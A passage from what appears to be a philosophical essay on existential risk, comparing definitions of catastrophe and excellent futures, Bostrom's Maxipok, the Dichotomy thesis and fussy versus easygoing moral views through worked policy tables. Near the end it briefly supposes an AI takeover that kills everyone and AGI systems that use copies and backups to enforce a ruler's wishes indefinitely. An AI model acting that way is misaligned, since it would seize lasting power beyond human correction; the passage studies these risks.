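If mediocre futures count as catastrophes, A goes from safest to most dangerous with the same forecasts, because 70% of its probability is in the mediocre class. Two people who both want to minimise existential risk could therefore support opposite policies. To understand why, each would need to know the other's risk estimate and which futures it covers.

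### People who reject the extinction benchmark

Greaves's approach assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, though she acknowledges that many people disagree. On some person-affecting views, the absence of future people isn't a loss to anyone. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord sometimes took comfort in a similar thought when he was younger. The philosopher James Lenman argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon. Others give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or believe that humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be good overall.

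The formula fails for people who think extinction would be an improvement. Suppose someone values the present outlook at −0.1 and extinction at 0. With an α of 50%, the right side of the formula is −0.05. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is more than −0.05, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction doesn't count, because it causes a loss of −0.1.

These people may still want a word for disasters such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, but they need a different benchmark. For those concerned about the harm to animals, Greaves suggests considering only the intrinsic value of human lives and asking how much of that value extinction would destroy. She leaves the other cases open.

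Bostrom has dealt with the disagreement in two ways. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, voluntary collective extinction shouldn't count as an existential disaster. By 2012 he counted every premature extinction as one, and said that an existential disaster didn't have to be bad overall. The later definition makes it easier to agree on whether a catastrophe has happened, but leaves open whether anyone should want to prevent it.

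*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, proposes separating the study of extinction and catastrophe from the ethics of human existence and extinction, because abstract definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe would help much. She would keep the concept evaluative and use it to choose which events to study, then analyse those events in more neutral terms. People who disagree about the value of human survival could then use the same estimate of the chance of nuclear war or permanent dictatorship, and decide for themselves whether to count that event as an existential catastrophe.

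## Deciding which futures count as excellent

Someone who wants a future close to the best humanity could achieve has to decide how close it must be. They should choose policy B if only near-best futures count, meaning those worth at least 0.9, but policy C if the threshold is 0.5, so that mostly-great futures count as well.

| Futures that count as excellent | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
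|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best only | 5% | 25% | 10% | B |
| Near-best and mostly great | 20% | 40% | 60% | C |

Neither line marks a natural boundary, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is nothing magical about their threshold of 0.5. The top of the scale is also open to doubt. A commenter on their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, wondered whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, which lie beyond the top. Those futures could matter. If one future in 100,000 were worth a million, it would add 10 to a prospect's expected value, while all the futures worth 1 or less could add at most 1 in total. Anyone who believes some futures are that valuable and that likely should move the top of the scale before setting a threshold below it.

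Most of the dispute is about which societies are above the threshold. People can agree on a threshold and still disagree about this, because 0.5 and 0.9 are fractions of the value of the best feasible future, which nobody has seen.

### Excellent outcomes and sudden improvements

The existential eucatastrophe, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced as the counterpart of existential catastrophe, is an event rather than a class of outcomes. They think the origin of life was probably one, and that the emergence of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others. Escaping from a totalitarian regime that had seemed permanent would also qualify. They call the chance of such an event *existential hope*. Greaves is more specific about the size: the increase in expected value must be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. She adds the industrial revolution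 as a plausible past example and successful space settlement as a possible future one.

The threshold for a eucatastrophe, like Greaves's threshold for a catastrophe, depends on how good the future is already expected to be, so it isn't much help in comparing policies. If an event must at least double expected value to count as a eucatastrophe, then guaranteeing a mostly great future would count under policy A, where it would raise expected value from 0.205 to 0.6, but not under policy C, where it would raise it from 0.40 to 0.6.

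Greaves also doubts that seeking eucatastrophes is a separate project from avoiding catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that people who try to prepare the world robustly for whatever comes are increasing existential hope. Greaves replies that if what comes is more danger, those people are reducing existential risk in a general way.

Her abstract model shows how increasing hope and reducing risk can coincide. Suppose the future is worth 0.8 if humanity achieves some goal and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is then 0.45. Success would raise it by 0.35 and failure would lower it by 0.35, a change of 78% either way. Success is then roughly a eucatastrophe and failure roughly a catastrophe, so making success more likely both increases hope and reduces risk.

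One result can be a catastrophe without the alternative being a eucatastrophe, or the reverse, when one of them is already almost certain. If the chance of success is 98% and expected value is 0.786, failure would destroy 87% of that value, but success would add only 0.014 because the expected value already reflects how likely it is. The same mismatch can arise when we would naturally call only one of the results an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one isn't, so the founding could be a eucatastrophe even if never founding one wouldn't be a catastrophe. Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that we can do much to bring about.

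### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill test which futures count as excellent by describing one they call *Common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it, choose among many cultures, and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and the natural world has recovered. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

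On a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", this future is at least mostly great, because what matters is that people can live the lives they want, and abundance and freedom are more or less enough for that.

Ordinary judgements about gambles seem to support it. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares a guarantee of Common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Its authors' intuitions strongly favour the guarantee. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider a more extreme gamble, with a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. By their common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify taking that gamble when we could have Common-sense utopia for certain.

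These judgements are weaker evidence than they seem. Rejecting the 10% gamble shows only that Common-sense utopia is above 0.1 on the scale, and rejecting the 0.1% gamble shows only that it is above 0.001. To count as mostly great, it has to be at least as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future, and to count as near-best, at least as good as a 90% chance. A person could easily reject the 10% and 0.1% gambles and be unsure about the 90% one.

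People may also reject a gamble for reasons unrelated to its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it. Someone might think it very wrong to stake everyone's life on a coin toss, but still think the coin toss is the better prospect. A cleaner test is to imagine that nobody chooses between the two prospects, and ask which one we would rather learn that humanity faces.

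### Flaws that the inhabitants might not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the intuitive judgement and conclude that only a narrow range of futures is even mostly great. In their first argument, they point out that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. People with many different moral outlooks see comparable wrongs today. Those who care about animals point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms every year, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases.

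An easygoing liberal can answer that wealth and knowledge will solve many of these problems. So Moorhouse and MacAskill look for flaws that could persist in a rich society where people get most of what they want for themselves.

Whether a future counts as excellent can depend on the size of its population. On the total view, a small society of very happy people might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a vast society, even if each person in the vast society were less happy. On a critical-level view, the vast society could be the worse of the two. The length of lives matters too, since a critical-level view can give a negative value to a future full of happy but very short lives. People living in a society of the wrong size would have no reason to complain about its size, because a bigger or smaller population needn't have made any of them better off.

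Digital beings could greatly outnumber biological ones, and society could give them too few rights or too many. If people own them like software, digital beings may live much worse lives than they could have, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. Giving them full voting rights may soon put them in control of most of society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

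Theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education help people on almost any theory. The implications would diverge for a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings. Such a civilisation might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy, friendship or knowledge. That future could be close to ideal on a hedonist theory, where only the quality of experience matters, but almost worthless on an objective list theory, where knowledge and friendship are good in themselves.

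Another question is how to use space. The first wave of settlement may capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available. If those resources go to whoever arrives first, a tiny number of people might control them. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, much may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, which others would see as an enormous missed opportunity.

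Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option here is safe, meaning good on most reasonable moral views. Their argument is convincing but incomplete. A flaw takes a future below the line only if it removes more than half of the achievable value, and how much it removes depends on the moral view. On a view that bliss and friendship can each make a life excellent, a future that contained mainly one of them might lose little value. The examples show that contented people could be living with a disastrous flaw, but not how many moral views imply that such flaws are disastrous.

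Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why a great future might seem closer than it is. People often expect that one more achievement would make their lives nearly ideal, then get used to it and want something else. Someone who moved into Common-sense utopia might do the same, and eventually notice how much better it could be. This is a reason to trust the first impression less, though getting used to something good doesn't prove it was far from the best.

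### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of its scores on each issue. If one flaw can ruin an otherwise wonderful future, a simple average would overstate its value. In their example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the single score of 0.03.

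In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. One factor has an average of 0.5, so the product of N independent factors has an average of 0.5 to the power N. With five factors:

- the average is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03
- the 75th percentile is 0.034, so three quarters of futures score below that
- the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48

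Moorhouse and MacAskill call the 99.9th percentile in this model the best feasible future, although elsewhere they define it as the 99.99th. The model's 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. If that is the top of the scale, a mostly great future needs a product of at least 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures reach it.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If a society instead does equally well on every factor, because whatever makes it wise about one question makes it wise about the others, the value is a single random number raised to the fifth power. The average rises to about 0.17, and about 13% of futures are mostly great, more than twenty times as many as under independence. Reality is probably somewhere between these two cases. A society that thinks carefully about animals might also think carefully about digital beings, but it could still choose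 the wrong population size.

The result also depends on the range of each factor. If no single mistake can remove more than half the value, so that each factor lies between 0.5 and 1, the average product is 0.24 instead of 0.03. Because no factor can be negative, the model cannot represent a future worse than extinction.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* pointed out a different problem, which arises from the number of factors. If value is the product of a great many factors, fixing one still leaves the rest wrong. The value of the future might rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the maximum, a tenfold improvement but still almost nothing. Protecting a civilisation that was otherwise going to get everything right could be far more valuable. The reply was that this is correct for 100 factors but maybe not for five. With five independent factors, perfecting one raises the average from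 about 0.03 to 0.06 of the maximum, a gain of three percentage points. Someone might also improve all the factors together, or act in a world where society has got all but one of them right.

The product model illustrates how a future could look good on most factors and still be worth little. It isn't evidence that there are five factors or that they are independent.

### Views on which more is always better

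Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument is more systematic. They call a moral view *fussy* if few futures come close to the best feasible one by its standards, and *easygoing* if many do. More exactly, a view is fussy if a mostly great future would be very unlikely, say below 1%, given that humanity survived but tried no harder than it does today to bring about the best outcomes.

The condition about effort is easy to overlook. Someone with a fussy view could accept Policy C's 60% chance of a mostly great future or better if they expected people to aim for such a future. The sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people design them.

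They first examine *linear* views, on which the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources, as it does at large scales on the total view. On these views, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach, so Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people, falls far short of being mostly great.

An excellent future also has to use its resources well. On a linear view, each region of space and time contributes separately to the total value, so there is some most efficient way to turn matter and energy into value, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the arrangement could be as big as a planet with a long history, or as small as a simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If hardly any other use of resources is even half as efficient, a civilisation that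 fills the universe with something else will fall short of a mostly great future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely because they expect value per unit of resources to have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which a few cases far exceed all the others. Wealth and city sizes are distributed this way, and the value of experiences may be too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would really have made the trade.

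Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, proposed that the pleasure and pain humans can feel vary in intensity by a factor of at least 100. They surveyed 97 adults about the most intense and second most intense pleasures and pains they could remember. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that over half rated the most intense experience at least twice as intense as the second. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the support for their hypothesis tentative. It comes from a small pilot that relied on people's memories and their ability to put a ratio on two feelings.

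Other evidence points the opposite way. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound rises roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does the same. If so, each additional unit of a pleasant stimulus adds less pleasure than the last. MacAskill and Assadi note that this could be true within each kind of experience even if the differences between kinds were enormous. For example, holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby might still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

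MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two ways of spending ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experience of your life so far. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible and spend the rest of the ten years at a neutral level. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about a thousand times better than your own best. They think the first option is intuitively better, or that it's at least unclear. But people may be unable to imagine the second, and humans didn't evolve to feel as good as possible, so other minds might reach much higher peaks.

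MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times better than the other worthwhile uses. This is compatible with Moorhouse and MacAskill calling their own argument fairly robust, because that argument requires a much smaller gap. For a linear view to be fussy, most of the likely uses only have to be less than half as good as the best.

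Even the smaller gap has to be between the best use of resources and the *likely* uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value, but that doesn't show that the likely uses have little value. As MacAskill and Assadi point out in rejecting a similar argument, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but it doesn't follow that General Motors is unlikely to make one.

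### Views with an upper limit

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. Many people find that fanatical. One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on value. If Common-sense utopia is already near the limit, making it a billion times bigger can't make it much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these *bounded* views are still fussy.

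A simple formula makes the steps easier to follow. Call the goodness of one Common-sense utopia, around one star, 1 unit, and let *x* units of good have the value:

v(x) = x / (x + 1)

One unit is worth 0.5, which is just enough to be mostly great. Nine units are worth 0.9, and no number of units is worth more than 1.

**A limit on the value of the whole universe.** The most natural bounded view applies the limit to everything that exists. But the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose they already supply a million units of value. Adding 99 units is then about 11 times as valuable as adding 9, almost exactly as it would be on a linear view, because we can only move along a tiny stretch of the curve, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. So this view is fussy in practice. It also oddly implies that what we should do today can depend on how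 well life went in ancient societies or distant galaxies.

One can avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference we make, meaning the value that Earth-originating life adds. Such views can violate stochastic dominance, as can the cautious difference-makers that Greaves and colleagues discussed. Someone who accepts such violations still needs a low limit, because with a very high one the curve is again nearly straight over the range we can reach.

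Even with a low limit, the result depends on how the view combines good things with bad things, such as lives of suffering. It can *aggregate separately*, applying the curve to the goods and to the bads and then subtracting one result from the other. Or it can *aggregate jointly*, subtracting the bads from the goods first and then applying the curve to what is left. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and none of bad. If the curve treats goods and bads alike, the values are:

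| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Joint | v(9) = 0.90 | 0.83 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, the single unit of bad outweighs all the extra good. The effect becomes extreme in a large civilisation. There are about 10²² stars within reach. If a civilisation settled all of them and devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, there would be one star system's worth of bad. The goods would be worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5, so the future would only just count as mostly great, and any more bad would take it below the line. As a share of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. If the value of bads has no lower limit, the view is stricter still.

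The calculation depends on what counts as a bad. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* found separate aggregation implausible, partly because nobody can say whether the units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies. If every moment of pain counts, hardly any civilisation could keep bads to one part in 10²². If only lives that are bad overall count, a painful hour in a happy life isn't counted, and a careful civilisation might stay within that limit.

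**Goods and bads counted jointly.** In this easygoing version, a future can contain a good deal of suffering and still be near-best, provided it contains enough good to leave a large surplus. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a small change can then move a future a long way along the value scale. If millions of galaxies of good and of bad exactly cancel out, the total is 0. Adding one Common-sense utopia around one star raises the value to 0.5, and the future goes from no better than extinction to mostly great. It's hard to believe that one more star system could make that much difference.

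The same commenter suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy star system to millions of galaxies then barely changes the value, because it barely changes the average or the population size. The reply traced the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and agreed that it solves the problem. But the limit still has to apply only to our own contribution, and the value of one region still depends on what happens elsewhere. The view may also make near-term extinction look very attractive. The commenter agreed that the view has these weaknesses and preferred the total view anyway.

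Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct, because only a narrow range of the possible views is easygoing and the views in that range have serious problems. Their argument shows that it is surprisingly hard to build a precise theory on which Common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things can get. It is a weaker reason to deny that the utopia is that good. The number of kinds of view on each side is little evidence of how plausible each one is, and linear views can be accused of fanaticism. Every theory in population ethics has a consequence that seems unacceptable, so a person can reasonably be more confident in the judgement about the utopia than in any theory that conflicts with it. That person would have a good reason to be easygoing, even without a worked-out theory to explain it.

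### Scoring the three policies again

The choice between an easygoing and a fussy view affects which futures are labelled "excellent". It also changes the score of every future in which humanity survives, and so the expected value of each policy. Suppose each class in the worked example keeps the same societies and probabilities, and only the scores change. An easygoing person might give the futures labelled mediocre in the example a score of 0.9, the mostly great ones 0.97 and the near-best ones 1. A fussy person might give them 0.001, 0.01 and 1. Both keep a hellish future at −1 and an empty one at 0.

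| Scores for mediocre, mostly great, near-best | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 0.6, 1 | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.40 | C |
| Easygoing: 0.9, 0.97, 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.745 | A |
| Fussy: 0.001, 0.01, 1 | 0.047 | 0.20 | 0.085 | B |

On the easygoing scores, policy A ranks first because survival alone secures at least 90% of the achievable value. All three classes in which civilisation survives now count as near-best, so the chance of a near-best future is 90% under A, 70% under B and 80% under C. Those are also the chances of avoiding a hellish or empty future. The two people who originally ranked the policies in opposite order would now both rank them A, C, B, because nearly all the probability falls on futures worth close to 0 or close to the maximum, much as Bostrom's defence of Maxipok requires.

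On the fussy scores, a society that the example called mostly great is worth only 0.01, too little to justify that label. C's main advantage was its 50% chance of such a society, which now adds 0.005 to its expected value instead of 0.30. Expected value now depends almost entirely on the chance of a near-best future minus the chance of a hellish one, so B ranks first despite having the highest chance of catastrophe.

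## Using one probability as the whole standard

Ranking policies by their chance of catastrophe, or by their chance of a near-best future, requires only one estimate for each policy and no scores for the futures in between. This saves a lot of work and argument, but it ignores every difference between futures on the same side of the chosen threshold. Whether the simplicity is worth the lost detail depends mainly on how many likely futures fall far from both ends of the scale, and on whether anyone can change which of them we get.

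### Bostrom's rule of thumb

When Bostrom introduced Maxipok in 2002, he defined an "okay outcome" as any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He argued that such disasters are likely enough, and the loss great enough, that reducing the risk should be the main consideration whenever we act out of concern for humanity as a whole. He also wanted a blunt rule for a practical reason: people who try to do good often spread their effort over projects that feel rewarding, and work on existential risk is rarely rewarding because the risks are abstract and don't yet make anyone suffer.

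Bostrom called Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", because every outcome above the line counts as good enough. Maximin is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out extinction completely, so the worst case is extinction whatever we do. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever would be best if we were doomed, which Bostrom says implies that we should all start partying. Maxipok avoids this absurd conclusion because it takes account of how likely the disaster is.

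Bostrom described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested that smaller lasting changes to humanity's course might matter as much as existential risks. In 2013 Bostrom replied, in a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If plausible futures vary continuously in value, it becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices". He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. He also complained that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and is no longer useful.

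### Why two clusters would be enough

Suppose every likely future is worth either about L or about H, where H is much higher, and a policy gives probability *p* of the higher value. Its expected value is then:

L + *p* × (H − L)

Policies differ only in *p*, so the best policy is the one with the highest *p*. The chance of the low value is 1 − *p*, so minimising the chance of the bad result also maximises the chance of the good one. The two people who ranked policies A, B and C in opposite orders would then have no reason to disagree.

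Dichotomy is a claim about the difference that human-originating life makes to the value of the universe. As MacAskill and Assadi state it, the probability is concentrated in one cluster of low or near-zero values and one cluster of high values, with little in between, whatever we do. Dichotomy is therefore false if any available action could move the future out of both clusters.

Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok takes two more assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi accept as fairly innocuous. They are that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the low cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. Together these support a precise version of Maxipok, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall also does nearly as much good as possible through its effect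 on the chance of catastrophe.

*Past and Future Trajectory Changes* considers how the value that results from human choices depends on their quality. If the only long-run equilibria are extinction and utopia, this relation looks like a step, and better choices help only if they change the outcome from extinction to utopia. If the relation looks more like a gentle slope, every improvement in our choices adds some value.

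It seems more natural to guess that possible outcomes range gradually from bad to good. For example, a dictator with permanent control of the world might want to maximise the good, maximise the bad, or do something in between. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy needs a reason to think that intermediate outcomes are very unlikely, and MacAskill and Assadi examine three such reasons.

### Whether surviving societies converge

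The first defence develops Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. Even if cultural evolution pushed all surviving societies into the same second-rate form, their futures would have about the same value, and we could still affect the long run only by changing the chance of catastrophe.

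The permanent dictator is also a problem for this defence, because he might discover what is good and not care. If learning what is good would inevitably change his motives, he could avoid learning it to protect his present preferences. More ordinary societies could also get morality wrong, ignore it, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on it. Evolutionary pressures may not make societies converge either, since future people will probably understand those pressures and could coordinate to resist them.

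A more interesting argument for convergence comes from economics. Suppose people have *quasilinear* preferences:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on moral goods, and U is how well the result satisfies their preferences. Each extra unit of x adds less to U than the last, while each extra unit of y adds about the same amount. Suppose f(x) is 1,000 times the natural logarithm of x, and g(y) is y. Another unit of personal spending adds about 1,000/x, and another unit of moral spending adds 1, so this person spends the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. With a wealth of 1,000 they give nothing, with 10,000 they give 90%, and with a billion they give 99.9999%. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak moral preference could determine how they use nearly all their resources.

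The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that people whose preferences don't level off will end up controlling most resources. MacAskill and Assadi point out that these preferences could be selfish. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or collect galaxies as a hobby. Preferences about status can have a similar effect. A person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Even people who spend their wealth on moral goals might have the wrong ones, such as filling space with temples to their god.

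In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter tried to repair the argument by distinguishing people who want to do whatever is right from people who want something specific, such as to help chickens. The first group will be unsure what is right, but theorems about rational agreement suggest that sharing information will make their moral beliefs more alike, so they will tend to create similar societies. Even if their shared beliefs were wrong, the resulting futures would cluster. The commenter accepts that sharing information won't settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

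This repair seems to assume too much. The standard agreement theorem assumes that people start from the same prior probabilities, which is doubtful for moral beliefs. Small remaining differences could also matter, because theories of wellbeing that agree about today's improvements diverge as people become more able to redesign lives. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that lives increasingly optimised for pleasure might even get worse by the standards of someone who values preference satisfaction.

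### Whether limits or extremes empty the middle

The second defence is that value has a low upper limit, so that almost any civilisation that survives gets close to it. MacAskill and Assadi note that this limit has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach, but high enough that the world isn't already near it. If the world were already near it, survival would offer no huge gain.

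Their more serious objection is that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. They imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. We can let that future happen, or create a technology that has probability *p* of bringing civilisation to a painless end first, but otherwise makes the hellish future ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, creating the technology is better only if *p* is above 0.9. (The paper says "less than 0.1", but that is the limit for the chance of the larger hell, which is 1 − *p*.)

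If suffering can always get worse in this way, hellish futures could differ enormously in how bad they are instead of all being about equally bad. Making one of them smaller might then do more good than anything else we could do. If there is a low limit on how good the future can be and no limit on how bad, humanity's survival could even be a bad prospect overall, and someone who concluded that wouldn't want to follow Maxipok.

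The third defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost all the other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". On this view, a civilisation either fills its part of the universe with valorium and scores close to 1, or does something else and scores close to 0. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the premise. They note that even if the distribution of value is fat-tailed, small changes in the thickness of the tail make a big difference to how much better the best uses are than the rest.

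These defences place the boundary between the clusters very differently, which affects what Maxipok recommends. If value has a low limit or good societies converge on the best form, most surviving civilisations are in the high cluster, and the probability to maximise is roughly the ordinary chance of survival. If only valorium counts for much, nearly all surviving civilisations are in the low cluster and count as existential catastrophes, including ones full of happy and free people. Someone following Maxipok would then have to maximise the chance of valorium. The easygoing scores for the three policies roughly match the first case and favour A, while the fussy scores roughly match the second and favour B. Two people could therefore accept Dichotomy and follow Maxipok but choose different policies.

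### Divided resources and mixed forecasts

MacAskill and Assadi offer two more general objections to Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that produce valorium hold 30% of the resources and the rest produce nothing worthwhile, the future is worth about 0.3. Individuals could also divide their budgets between selfish, moral and mistaken goals. We could change the division, for instance by slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before space settlement. That might raise the value of the future a little without preventing anything drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

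This works even for people who believe in valorium. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks it very likely that the best uses of resources are far better than most others. The commenter also thinks that, if we avoid catastrophe, nearly all our positive impact depends on whether humanity reflects comprehensively on morality and what percentage of resources it uses in line with the results. That percentage could be anything from 0 to 100, so this view allows for futures throughout the middle of the scale.

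Another commenter argued that division could support Dichotomy if there are enough groups. Suppose each group has an equal share of resources and an independent 30% chance of using it perfectly, and otherwise wastes it. With two groups, the future is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. With 10,000 groups, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, and about 97% of surviving futures are worth between 0.29 and 0.31. Surviving futures then cluster tightly, though not near the best possible value, and the priority might be to avoid extinction until the division takes place.

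I think this is the best reply to the objection, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the groups succeed or fail independently. If they all inherit the same early institutions or ideas, they could all do well or all do badly, and their futures would no longer cluster. The second is that nobody can change the 30%. Raising it to 33% for every group would make the average surviving future a tenth better. The commenter may be right to expect that the average is hard to influence, but having more groups doesn't by itself make it so.

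The second general objection is that when someone is unsure between a two-cluster forecast and a different kind of forecast, averaging them usually gives something in between. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that all surviving civilisations converge on a near-best future, and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly over the whole scale from 0 to 1. Their combined forecast has a peak near 1 but also plenty of probability in the middle.

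MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because the views that imply Dichotomy might also imply that much more is at stake. The futures those views describe could then dominate the average even if the views were unlikely. Philosophers disagree about how to compare stakes across moral theories, and even about whether such comparisons make sense. Some methods do give the valorium view higher stakes, but they also seem to lead to fanaticism. If a view on which valorium is 1,000 times better than most other uses deserves extra weight, so do views on which it is 100,000 or ten billion times better. It seems unreasonable to lower our confidence a hundredfold each time the stakes rise a hundredfold, so the most extreme view would always dominate the average.

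Uncertainty is a stronger objection to Dichotomy as an exact claim than to Maxipok as a guide. Suppose someone is 95% confident that futures form two clusters. Their forecast gives some probability to futures between the clusters, but at most 5%. Ignoring those futures will usually do little harm, unless they are unusually easy to improve.

### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

A separate defence of Maxipok allows for futures of intermediate value. On this view, which MacAskill and Assadi call *persistence skepticism*, the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. World wars, dictatorships and changes in moral values will have made no predictable difference in a million years. Futures in which humanity survives might then vary enormously in value, but we couldn't influence which one we get.

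This would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. A permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe only because it lasts, so a sceptic who thinks no dictatorship can last has no special reason to prevent one. The narrower rule also wouldn't favour work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, which Ord ranks as the highest priority, because even an AI takeover that killed everyone could leave behind a civilisation of human origin.

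MacAskill and Assadi's main reply is that some events may be permanent because they cause *lock-in*, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution or a ruler's wishes indefinitely. Unlike human officials, AI systems can make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places, and reload the originals to check that their goals haven't changed.
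- Groups that settle space might keep whatever they first acquire. The distances between stars are vast and targets are hard to hit, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources that an attacker wants. A group might therefore hold a star system against a much richer enemy.

Brief events could also matter if they affect how lock-in happens. A dictator might take power for ten years and use that time to find ways to stay for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the regime could become permanent.

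A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that AGI would be so stable. It would keep learning, and new evidence could change how it pursues its goals, or even what the concepts in those goals mean. Rational agents also sometimes have reasons to act randomly, which might occasionally let people escape. Small chances add up over such long periods. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year has only about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten million years.

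A defender of persistence skepticism must show that the regime would eventually collapse and that its effects would disappear too. Those effects might last if the regime had already decided who settled which stars, or had passed its values on to whoever replaced it. MacAskill and Assadi's estimate that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction is a judgement rather than a calculation, so it deserves only modest confidence. But even a modest chance of lock-in makes it worth asking what would be locked in.

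### What each rule ignores

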